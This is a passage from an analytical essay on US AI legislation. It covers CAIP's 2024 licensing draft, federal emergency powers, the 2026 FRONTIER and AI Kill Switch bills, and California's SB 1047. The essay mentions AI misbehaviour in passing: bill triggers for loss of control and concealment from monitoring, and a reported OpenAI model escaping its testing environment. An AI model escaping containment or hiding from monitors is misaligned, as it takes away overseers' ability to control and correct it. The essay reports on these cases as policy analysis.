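One of those concerned the draft's proposed registry of high-performance AI hardware. Chilson wrote that anybody who tried to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. Mowshowitz confirmed that the draft tracked such hardware but asked what would count as high-performance, and the charge depends on the answer. A registry limited to data-centre processors costing tens of thousands of dollars would affect few private citizens, but one that also covered the processors in gaming computers would bring about the surveillance that Howard had predicted the year before. The agency could have changed what counted, because its rulemaking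 authority included the power to update technical definitions.

### Congress and the courts

When the draft came out, Chilson posted a passage of section 6 and wrote that it "attempts to route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". Mowshowitz reproduced the clauses and examined them one at a time. This is the best-supported part of the criticism, though the essay in Reason overstated one point by claiming that the draft tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act.

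Under that law, a major regulation normally cannot take effect for 60 days, and Congress can strike it down with a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can already lift the delay in an emergency. The draft would have let the administrator lift it after notifying Congress that waiting would leave a major security risk uncontained. This would have waived only the waiting period, and Congress would have kept its power to disapprove the rule.

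The next clause was harder to defend. Once Congress has disapproved a rule, the law bars the agency from reissuing it in "substantially the same" form. The draft would have counted a new rule as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent.

If the agency set a threshold at 10^24 FLOP and Congress rejected the rule because it caught too many companies, the agency could reissue it at 1.2×10^24 FLOP. That would spare almost nobody, since the training runs of different models vary by factors of ten or a hundred. The agency could even lower the threshold to 0.8×10^24 FLOP, the opposite of what Congress wanted. To block the new rule, Congress would have to pass a second resolution and either get the president's signature or override a veto. Under the other clause, the reissued rule could apply from the first day.

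Mowshowitz conceded that Chilson had "a strong point" here. He called the 20 percent rule "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed outright.

The draft also limited judicial review. If the agency made a definition or a scoring criterion stricter, a court could set the change aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded the authority of the office. American courts can ordinarily strike down a regulation because the agency reasoned badly or ignored the evidence. Under this clause, a badly reasoned change within the administrator's authority would stand unless the challenger could prove that removing it was safe, which is very hard when nobody can yet measure the models' risks. A challenger could presumably still argue that an unconstitutional rule exceeded the administrator's authority.

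Mowshowitz disliked the clause and at first expected a judge to laugh at it, though he thought the two exceptions made it tolerable. His defence underrates how lopsided the clause was, because the high standard of proof protected only rules that became stricter. A company challenging a tighter rule had to meet that standard, while a safety group challenging a looser rule did not.

Chilson described a related provision as a "one-way ratchet" because the administrator could update rules freely but would find it difficult to "weaken or loosen" them. Mowshowitz's account does not mention that wording, but it describes a clause with the same tendency, requiring the agency to review its thresholds for high-concern systems every year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz objected that the review should also remove thresholds that had become unnecessary. By Chilson's account, agency employees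 could face prosecution for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties under the act, which would give a cautious official one more reason to enforce it.

Jules Robins, the only person who took up Mowshowitz's public invitation to read the bill, praised this tilt. Robins liked that a second official would have legal standing to contest an agency head who was not cautious enough. Robins also wanted fewer checks on the agency, reasoning that the system already depended on officials who believed in its purpose. But Robins saw "potential for overreach" and doubted that any framework flexible enough for the problem could avoid it.

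Another clause in section 6 dealt with the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. The draft stated that Congress meant to delegate this authority and that courts should interpret the act broadly. The criticism is weaker here, because providing the clear statement that the doctrine requires is not evading the courts. Critics may still object to Congress handing over so much power.

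Chilson also objected that fines and fees would fund the agency, which would give it a reason to impose them and weaken Congress's control of its budget. Mowshowitz found application fees in the draft, with no amounts, and did not discuss where fines would go. Agencies commonly charge applicants for the cost of reviewing their applications. Fines are more troubling, because an agency that keeps them gains money whenever it finds a violation. Green-Lowe did not dispute Chilson's objection in the letter.

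### Who deserves a permit

Chilson wrote that the agency could attach conditions to permits "arbitrarily". That overstates its power, because the draft provided for published scoring rules, appeals and access to the courts. But the draft also gave officials wide discretion to consider an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans when scoring its application, which is a more sensitive matter than permit conditions.

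This was Mowshowitz's other main concession. He inferred that officials could refuse a permit to a company that had followed the rules if they were uncomfortable with it or it had annoyed them. He wrote that the clause could be "a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit", or a way to lock out newcomers, who have had no time to build a reputation.

Mowshowitz nevertheless saw a reason to let the agency judge applicants. A fixed list of technical requirements encourages companies to satisfy the letter of each one while ignoring its purpose. To protect the public from such companies, the list would have to be much stricter for everybody. An agency that can judge applicants can trust careful companies and stay flexible. But somebody in government then has to decide who is trustworthy, and Mowshowitz admitted that the draft required more trust than he was willing to give.

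The random panels offered some protection, because an administrator who disliked a company could not choose the three judges for its case. But the administrator still appointed every judge in the pool. The scoring rules might have limited the judges further, but the draft left most of the criteria for the agency to write. A company would assemble expensive hardware and staff and collect as many points as it could without knowing whether they would be enough.

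For civil libertarians, the reputation factor is probably the most serious defect in the ordinary permit system. A safety agency has good reason to ask whether an applicant can protect its model weights from theft, but reputation is a much looser test. A hostile administration could use it against a company whose chatbot or owner it disliked without mentioning politics. The drafters could have removed much of the danger by limiting the factor to an applicant's record of safety violations.

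### The severability clause

Most large statutes contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. CAIP's version began with a warning that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. The technology-policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt wrote that the clause almost literally meant that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution" and that courts therefore could not strike down the law.

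That is a misreading of the clause, which set out what courts should do if they found parts of the act unconstitutional. They were to keep the rest in force unless this would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. They were also to "amend" the offending part so that it reduced those risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution".

Mowshowitz had skipped the clause until he saw Mittelsteadt's complaint, but he ended up defending it. He observed that the instruction to keep the remainder of the act was weaker than the usual one, because it let a court strike down more of the act when leaving a fragment would do harm. He also liked the instruction to amend, "if legal", and compared it to the 2012 challenge to the Affordable Care Act, in which the Supreme Court upheld the penalty for going without health insurance as a tax. He thought that if the justices had decided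 the penalty was not a tax, it would have been sensible to let them turn it into one.

The instruction may not be legal, because American courts interpret statutes and strike them down but generally decline to write them. It would also have encouraged overreach. A legislature that expects judges to trim an unconstitutional rule back to the constitutional maximum has little reason to draft carefully, since even if it loses in court, it keeps the broadest rule the Constitution allows. Until a court narrowed the rule, developers would have to obey it as written or risk prosecution. Mittelsteadt misread the clause, but it did deserve an objection.

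Mowshowitz concluded that people objected to the draft because it was well drafted and would work. That explains some of the hostility, including the complaint that the bill would "regulate math", but not the objections he shared to the 20 percent rule and the reputation factor.

### The 2025 revision

A year later, the group published a narrower bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced on 29 April that the bill would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and those who built narrow AI with limited applications. That threshold is ten times Howard's figure for a model like GPT-4. The company in the example above, with its run of 3×10^24 FLOP, would not have had to register anything unless it spent at least $1 billion on training. Green-Lowe's claim that weather models were exempt is doubtful for the 2024 draft but fits the 2025 bill.

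In the later version of the bill, independent auditors would take over much of the technical judgement. They would have to confirm that a developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe before it could get a deployment permit. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit. The Center for AI Policy mentioned permits only for deployment, whereas the 2024 draft had also required them for hardware, training and the possession of weights. Its summary of the bill also omits criminal penalties, which the announcement of the earlier draft had listed among the key provisions.

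The bill still required data centres to identify their customers and meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity. It also kept hardware monitoring, a standard of care for developers, and emergency powers, which now came with compensation for innocent parties. The administrator could still change the technical thresholds by regulation.

The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the bill was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but described it as roughly the minimum needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The Center offered to help any congressional office that wanted to split off a small part of the bill, and had three smaller policies ready for offices that wanted less.

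The spending floor and the auditors address many of the complaints about breadth and official discretion, but not the objection to prior approval itself. A developer whose model had passed its audit would still have to wait for a federal office to allow the release.

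## How far did the draft's emergency powers reach?

Under CAIP's 2024 draft, the federal government could have responded to an emergency by ordering every frontier developer in the country to stop work and seizing their model weights. Chilson called these powers "dictatorial" in Reason. He probably overstated how long an official could use them without the president's approval, but the powers were about as broad as he described and went well beyond what federal law then allowed against an American AI company.

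### What officials could do

By Mowshowitz's account, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk related to AI, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, halt activities related to frontier AI, require safety precautions, limit access to hardware, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. A final clause added "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the administrator thought necessary against an imminent major security risk, so the list gives examples more than it sets a limit. In Mowshowitz's summary, the word "imminent" appears only in this clause, not in the test for declaring the emergency.

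Chilson wrote in Reason that once the president had declared an emergency, the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software. By his account, guards could enforce emergency orders by "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" and by taking full control of buildings or equipment. The administrator could also call on the FBI and the federal marshals and direct other federal officers. Mowshowitz does not mention guards or destruction, but Chilson quoted the bill's wording on the guards, and Green-Lowe did not deny any of these powers.

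Chilson listed subpoenas, compelled testimony and raids in the same passage. These are less unusual than they sound, because many federal agencies can issue subpoenas and search premises with a warrant. He objected more specifically that the agency could use these powers for "proactive" investigations, before it had evidence that anyone had broken the law.

Under the draft, ignoring an emergency order would have been a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, the same as training a model after being refused permission. Mowshowitz described the offence as ignoring the order and failing to take steps within one's power to comply. By that description, an engineer with no access to the servers would presumably not be liable, but a chief executive who kept a model running while lawyers contested the order would be.

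An agency that seized weights to protect the public would acquire a working copy of a system it considered too dangerous for anyone to use, a problem that neither man discussed. Howard had feared the power of the few people with full access, and after a seizure those people would be officials. Requiring the agency to lock the weights away or delete them would reduce the danger. Seizure would also do little about a model whose weights were already public.

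### Two months, six months or a year

In an essay for Reason, Chilson gave the length of an emergency as six months, and Green-Lowe gave it as two months in a correction. Both were describing an administrator who shuts down the industry without the president. Mowshowitz gave a year, but for an emergency declared by the president, so his figure does not conflict with either of the others.

Neither Chilson nor Green-Lowe quoted the clause that would settle their disagreement. Green-Lowe's figure is more likely to be right, because he ran the organization that wrote the bill and was correcting one specific number. But his letter was unreliable about weather models, so his word is not conclusive.

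The two figures might also describe the same rule. If an administrator's order could last six months but needed the president's approval to continue past the second month, Chilson would have given the right maximum but left out the condition. The draft may also have changed between readings. A clause in section 6 refers to the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but Mowshowitz found appeals in section 11 and emergency powers in section 16, so the drafters had apparently moved sections without updating the reference.

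On Green-Lowe's figure, the timeline would be as follows:

1. The administrator acts alone, and the order takes effect.
2. After two months, the order lapses unless the president approves.
3. A presidential emergency lasts for up to a year.
4. After that year, the emergency ends unless Congress extends it.

If the president waited until the end of the second month to declare the emergency, the industry could be closed for 14 months before Congress had to vote. Two months is also a long time for the administrator, a single appointed official, to halt an industry without the president's agreement. A president can approve an order in an afternoon, so the draft could have limited the administrator to a few days without slowing the response much.

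Neither Mowshowitz nor Chilson describes a hearing designed for emergency orders, a deadline for a court to rule, or a duty to lift an order once the danger has passed. A company could presumably still have sued under ordinary law, but without a fast procedure the case could easily have outlasted the emergency.

### What federal law already allowed

Presidents already had considerable emergency powers when CAIP published its draft in April 2024, though Congress had written none of them with AI in mind. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the general procedure but gives a president no new powers by itself. A president who declares an emergency under it must name the other statutes he or she intends to use, and the declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it.

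The draft limited renewals more strictly than the 1976 act, and its critics did not give it credit for this. Under existing law, a president can renew an emergency alone, every year, indefinitely. Congress can end one earlier, but the president can veto its resolution, so in practice Congress needs "veto-proof majorities in both houses" (Federation of American Scientists, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*). Under CAIP's draft, the president would have needed Congress's approval for a second year. The safeguard would be weaker if the president could declare a new emergency over a slightly different risk, and Mowshowitz mentions no rule against that in his summary.

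After declaring an emergency, presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets them block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, provided that the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A president could use it to stop an American developer from selling access to a Chinese company, but would find it much harder to use against a developer that trained a model in Texas for American customers. The act also exempts most trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer that published its weights would probably make a similar argument.

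The Defense Production Act applies directly to domestic companies. Bullock and colleagues explain that its first title lets the president put government contracts ahead of private ones and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, the definition of which Congress has repeatedly widened. In theory, the Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritise different work. That would amount to a partial licensing regime without a vote in Congress.

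Bullock and colleagues thought this unlikely. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the act for its traditional purpose, to get companies to make more goods such as masks and ventilators. Critics of Executive Order 14110 had already argued that the statute concerns production and cannot support restrictions. Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious when the government was only asking for reports, but it would be considerably stronger against an order to stop training.

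Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 most resembles a kill switch. The president may close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, remove their equipment, or let the government use them in return for compensation, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. A separate subsection covers wire communication, but only during a war or a threat of war. Congress had transmitters in mind, and a president would have to read the section very broadly to close a data centre. Bullock and colleagues ranked it among the less promising authorities for overseeing AI.

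A president did eventually use export controls, which need no declared emergency, against a frontier model. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. According to the Institute for Law & AI, on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model because of concerns about the cyber capabilities of the company's most powerful models. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described the block as temporary.

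Bullock and colleagues note that export controls generally do not cover software made available to the public without restriction. The government could therefore force Anthropic to withdraw a model that ran on Anthropic's own servers, but would have had much more trouble with a company that had already posted its model's weights online.

CAIP's draft would have removed most of these obstacles. Officials could have ordered an American company to stop training or running a model even if no foreign buyer, defence contract or radio transmitter was involved. They could also have stopped the whole industry at once and taken possession of model weights, which none of the existing statutes clearly allowed in peacetime.

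### Seizures, hearings and compensation

The leading case on presidential emergency powers is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization, weakest when he acts against its will, and somewhere in between when Congress has said nothing. Later courts have treated that opinion as the main guide.

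A president who seized an AI laboratory in 2024 would have lacked authorization from Congress, as Truman did in *Youngstown*. CAIP's draft would have expressly given the president that authorization, and Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* treats presidential power as strongest when Congress has authorized its use. The case would therefore have done little to restrain the draft's emergency powers. An opponent would have had to rely on constitutional rights that bind both Congress and the president, including freedom of speech, due process and the right to compensation for property.

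Due process usually requires notice and a hearing before the government takes somebody's property. In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), when it upheld a law that let federal officials immediately close a mine that endangered the public. It did so partly because the owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. An emergency order against an AI developer could probably survive on the same basis, but only if the government offered a similarly fast hearing. The draft did not include one, which made it harder to defend.

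Whether the government owes compensation depends heavily on what it does. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine the government had taken over during the Second World War. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court refused to compensate the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered closed so that the miners would move to more useful mines. The government had never taken possession of the gold mines. The Court had also refused, in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), to compensate oil companies whose depots in Manila the army had destroyed to keep them from advancing Japanese troops.

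Under these cases, the government would probably owe money if it occupied a data centre and ran it, but it might owe nothing if it ordered the same data centre to stop training for a year or destroyed a set of weights to prevent a catastrophe. An official worried about the budget would therefore have a reason to prefer a moratorium on the whole industry to taking over one dangerous project.

A statute can promise compensation that the Constitution does not require, as Gladstone AI's plan and the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill did in some cases. Such a promise makes officials weigh the cost of a false alarm and gives companies less reason to resist an order.

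### Would a president act anyway?

Civil libertarians have good historical reasons to distrust emergency powers. In 1973, a special Senate committee reported that the country had been in a declared state of emergency continuously since March 1933. Truman's Korean War declaration was still in force 20 years after the fighting had stopped. The committee counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave presidents extra authority during a declared emergency.

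Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to end this practice, but emergencies continued to last long after their causes had ended. President Carter declared one in November 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades. When President Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, both houses voted to end it. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress could not override the veto.

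That year, senators proposed the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The Federation of American Scientists described this as inverting the existing system, because an emergency would end, rather than continue, if Congress did nothing. CAIP's draft used the same principle but set the deadline at a year. A deadline of 30 or 60 days would have answered much of the historical objection and still left time to deal with a sudden threat.

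An AI emergency could also be unusually hard to end. Floods recede and strikes are settled, but a dangerous training method remains dangerous once people know it. If the emergency is that somebody could build a certain kind of model, it could last as long as the knowledge and the chips exist, and a president could honestly conclude every year that the risk was still there. At some point the response is a long-term policy rather than an emergency measure, and Congress should decide it by ordinary law.

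Mowshowitz knew this history and said he hated states of emergency, but he defended the section. He asked what a president should do after concluding that an AI system poses an imminent threat to human survival. Asking Congress for a new law could take months. He thought presidents already had the power in practice to shut down such a system, and that it was worse to use that power under another name. One reader of his essay wondered whether, in a real emergency, the government would fire missiles at Google's data centres and argue about the law afterwards.

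The export-control order of June 2026 supports Mowshowitz's prediction. The administration was worried about one company's model and acted without waiting for Congress, using a power designed to keep technology from foreigners. Americans lost access too. The Institute for Law & AI called the result a de facto licensing regime and concluded that federal legislation was urgent.

This argument justifies a statute about AI emergencies, but not the one CAIP drafted. If presidents will act regardless of what the law allows, the reason to legislate is to make them state their grounds, act for a limited time and answer to a court. A law that only adds powers leaves the improvised ones in place, so a president can use whichever is most convenient. To get the benefit Mowshowitz wanted, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful one.

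### Two bills from July 2026

House members introduced two bills with emergency powers of this kind in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill on frontier AI sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, sets out emergency orders in section 8. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Congress had passed neither bill when Steptoe's tracker of federal AI legislation ended in August.

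| | CAIP draft | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National security risk related to AI | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, concealment from monitoring, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
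| Decision-maker | Administrator, then president | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Duration | Two months for the administrator (six, according to Chilson); up to a year for the president; longer only with Congress | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | No limit stated |
| Review | Chilson and Mowshowitz describe no special procedure | Administrative hearing, then a federal district court once the order is final | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
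| Penalty for defiance | 10 to 25 years in prison | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day |

Unlike CAIP's draft, both bills require an order to name a particular developer or company, so neither secretary could declare a general moratorium. Neither bill mentions seizing weights or posting guards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could start with a provisional order if they made a preliminary judgement that the danger was imminent. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence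 supported it.

A final order would need a written finding that stated the factual basis for the order, and it would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would also have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once they were met. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office adds that Congress would receive every order, along with a report twice a year.

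Renewal is a weak point because a provisional order, followed by a final order and three renewals, could last 405 days without Congress ever having to vote. That is longer than the one-year presidential period in CAIP's draft. Requiring fresh findings does make it harder to continue an order out of habit, but the same official makes all of them.

The restriction on the courts is a bigger problem. A developer could not ask a judge to review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, which could take 45 days. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. On a narrow reading, a developer that accepted the law as valid but argued that a particular order suppressed its speech would still have to wait. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports a residual emergency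 power "subject to prompt judicial review" in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, but a 45-day wait is hard to describe as prompt.

The AI Kill Switch Act provides for faster review than CAIP's draft but is looser in almost every other respect. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would be denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order would stay in force throughout, and the bill, unlike CAIP's draft, sets no end date.

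The trigger for the emergency powers is also broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition requires no injury or damage. AI systems often misunderstand what people want, so a determined official could probably find a qualifying incident at most large companies. The main protection is that the Secretary's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

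In another respect, the trigger may be too narrow. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an impending risk. The Kill Switch Act also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. When the bill appeared, Roll Call reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before. Lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies to a model that escapes from a test. The FRONTIER Act avoids this question by covering a developer's internal use of its models.

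One provision of the Kill Switch Act applies to individual users. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the company's terms of service. After an incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions, even for someone whose only identified risk is breaking the company's own rules. The bill would let the company appeal but not the user. Limiting suspensions to people who pose a risk of another covered incident would remove most of this problem without weakening the power to shut down a dangerous model.

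Lieu said in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that the government needed "clear authority and process" for such shutdowns. His bill supplies the authority but does not change the president's other powers. The FRONTIER Act would go further by making section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order issued any other way. In Jackson's terms, a president who ignored the procedure would be acting against the will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest.

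The exclusivity rule would not necessarily have prevented the order against Anthropic, because it applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. An administration could instead say that it wanted to keep a valuable technology away from foreign intelligence services, and use export controls as before. To close that gap, Congress would have to base the rule on what an order does, for example by requiring the same hearing and time limits whenever a federal order takes a frontier model away from the American public.

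## Was California's SB 1047 a licensing law?

SB 1047 was not a licensing law, because no version of it required developers to get an official's approval before training or releasing a model. The early versions would, however, have let a new state office write binding rules for some developers and exposed company officers to perjury charges. The legislature removed the office and the perjury provision in August 2024. Many of the accusations against the bill were therefore accurate for only some versions of it.

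State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. So did Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August, so arguments about the bill in spring and in late summer were often about different rules.

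### The positive safety determination

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and account for what others might later do to the model, such as removing its safeguards.

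A model had a hazardous capability if somebody could use it to cause one of these harms, and would have found the harm significantly harder to cause without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
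- another threat to public safety of comparable severity

It is hard to rule out a capability in a model that does not exist yet, but the bill offered one fairly easy way to do it. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capability, or than a model that already had a determination of its own. This would have helped companies that were behind the leader, but not a company building the most capable model in the world, which was the bill's main concern.

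A developer that made the determination had to send a certificate explaining its reasons, signed under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The bill set no waiting period and gave the Division no power to reject the certificate, so training could start immediately.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it took on many more duties:

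1. Before training, it had to protect the weights against theft, build the capability to shut the model down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a detailed safety protocol.
2. It could not start training if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that somebody, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms.
3. After training, it had to test the model and see whether it could make the determination now.
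4. If it still could not, it had to add reasonable safeguards before release, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.
5. Every year, a senior officer had to certify that the company was complying.

So a developer that failed to make the determination had to take more precautions but did not face a ban. The prohibitions were in the second and fourth steps, and the developer applied them to itself. The state could challenge the developer's judgment only by going to court afterwards.

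### What a violation would have cost

The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing developers. Under the February text, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for each later one. For a model that cost $150 million excluding labour, the maximum would be $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for each later one.

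By June the bill based the maximum penalties on the cost of computing power alone. If computing power accounted for $110 million of the $150 million, the two maximums would fall to $11 million and $33 million.

A court could also order the developer to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The February text attached no such condition to the civil penalty, so a developer could in principle owe millions of dollars for a defective safety protocol that had hurt nobody. The percentages were ceilings, however, and a judge could award much less.

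### Four versions of the bill

The table compares four versions of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024): the text as introduced, the amended version of 8 April, the text as it stood on 5 June, and the final bill, which contained the August amendments.

| | 7 February | 8 April | 5 June | Final, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
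| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar ability | Over 10^26 operations, or enough computation to match the performance of a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | As in June, plus models fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million; a state agency sets the computing figures from 2027 |
| Certification | Reasons for a positive safety determination; otherwise yearly compliance | As in February, but with protection for good-faith errors | Reasons for a "limited duty exemption", which is optional; otherwise yearly compliance | Statement of compliance |
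| Perjury | Applies to the certificate filed before training | As in February | Also applies to certificates filed after training and every year | None |
| Frontier Model Division | Receives certificates and writes guidance, some of it binding | As in February | As in February, with regular reviews of its guidance | Gone; a Board of Frontier Models approves regulations |
| Attorney general | Must sue on reasonable cause; penalties of 10 and 30 percent of non-labour development cost | As in February | May sue after finding a violation; penalties of 10 and 30 percent of computing cost, starting in 2026 | May sue; can demand the full safety protocol and audit report |

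The most important change for small developers came in June, when the bill was narrowed to models that met both the computing threshold and a new $100 million threshold for training cost. Under the February version, a model could be covered because of its benchmark scores, however little it had cost to train. As algorithms improved, that version would have covered cheaper and cheaper models.

Chilson nevertheless wrote in Reason that the Division would set the threshold of computing power or expense. The version of the bill from later in June did let the Division change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. Even if a hostile Division had cut the computing threshold to almost nothing, it would have had no authority over a model that cost $50 million.

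In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) pointed out that the bill also covered models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, but did not apply the cost floor to them. The August amendments added a floor of $10 million for these models. The firm was wrong, though, to claim that anybody who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and a company that adapted a model became its developer only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations to do so.

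### Could the Division block a model?

Chilson wrote that if the Division disliked a research proposal, it could impose custom conditions "or block it entirely". None of the bill's four versions gave any office that power. Developers did not submit proposals, and the Division had nothing to approve. In the February version, its duties were to review the yearly certificates, publish summaries, advise the attorney general about possible violations, issue guidance and accredit private auditors. A developer that made its safety determination after training could file the certificate up to 30 days after the model went on sale, so the certificate was not an application for permission.

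Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government to train or release a model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed, denying in its analysis of 18 June that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". The committee was rewriting the bill at the time, so it was hardly neutral, but the bill's text supports its conclusion.

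The Division had more power than those denials suggest. Under the February text, a developer without a positive safety determination had to implement "all covered guidance", which included the Division's own. The developer's safety protocol also had to meet any "other criteria" that the Division stated in guidance. Although guidance is usually optional, the Division could have used it to write new safety requirements that were binding on every such developer. It could have set conditions too demanding for any frontier developer to meet, though it could not have singled out one company's project, as Chilson suggested. Both guidance provisions were still in the bill on 5 June.

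The committee's amendments then brought the bill closer to licensing. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a private auditor before using or releasing a covered model, and the Division would have decided which auditors could issue one. A developer whose auditor refused would have had to find another or keep the model off the market. This was effectively prior approval, though not by an official. The amendments appear in the same document as the denial that the bill was a licensing regime.

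By early August, a16z was objecting to a duty to "retain a third-party auditor". The final bill required a yearly audit and a report, but it did not require developers to obtain a certificate before release.

Chilson also claimed that the Division could approve a plan, later decide that it had been unreasonable, and punish the company. The Division could not approve plans, and only a court could impose penalties. But he was right that developers risked being judged with hindsight. Under the February version of the bill, a safety determination was unreasonable if the developer had not taken into account a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk was foreseeable if another developer, the Division or certain other bodies had identified it by the time the model was released. A company could therefore make a careful determination in January, train the model for six months, and find that the determination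 had become unreasonable because a rival identified a new risk in May.

The legislature softened this rule early. By 20 March, a developer that had made an error in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the precautions it had skipped (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

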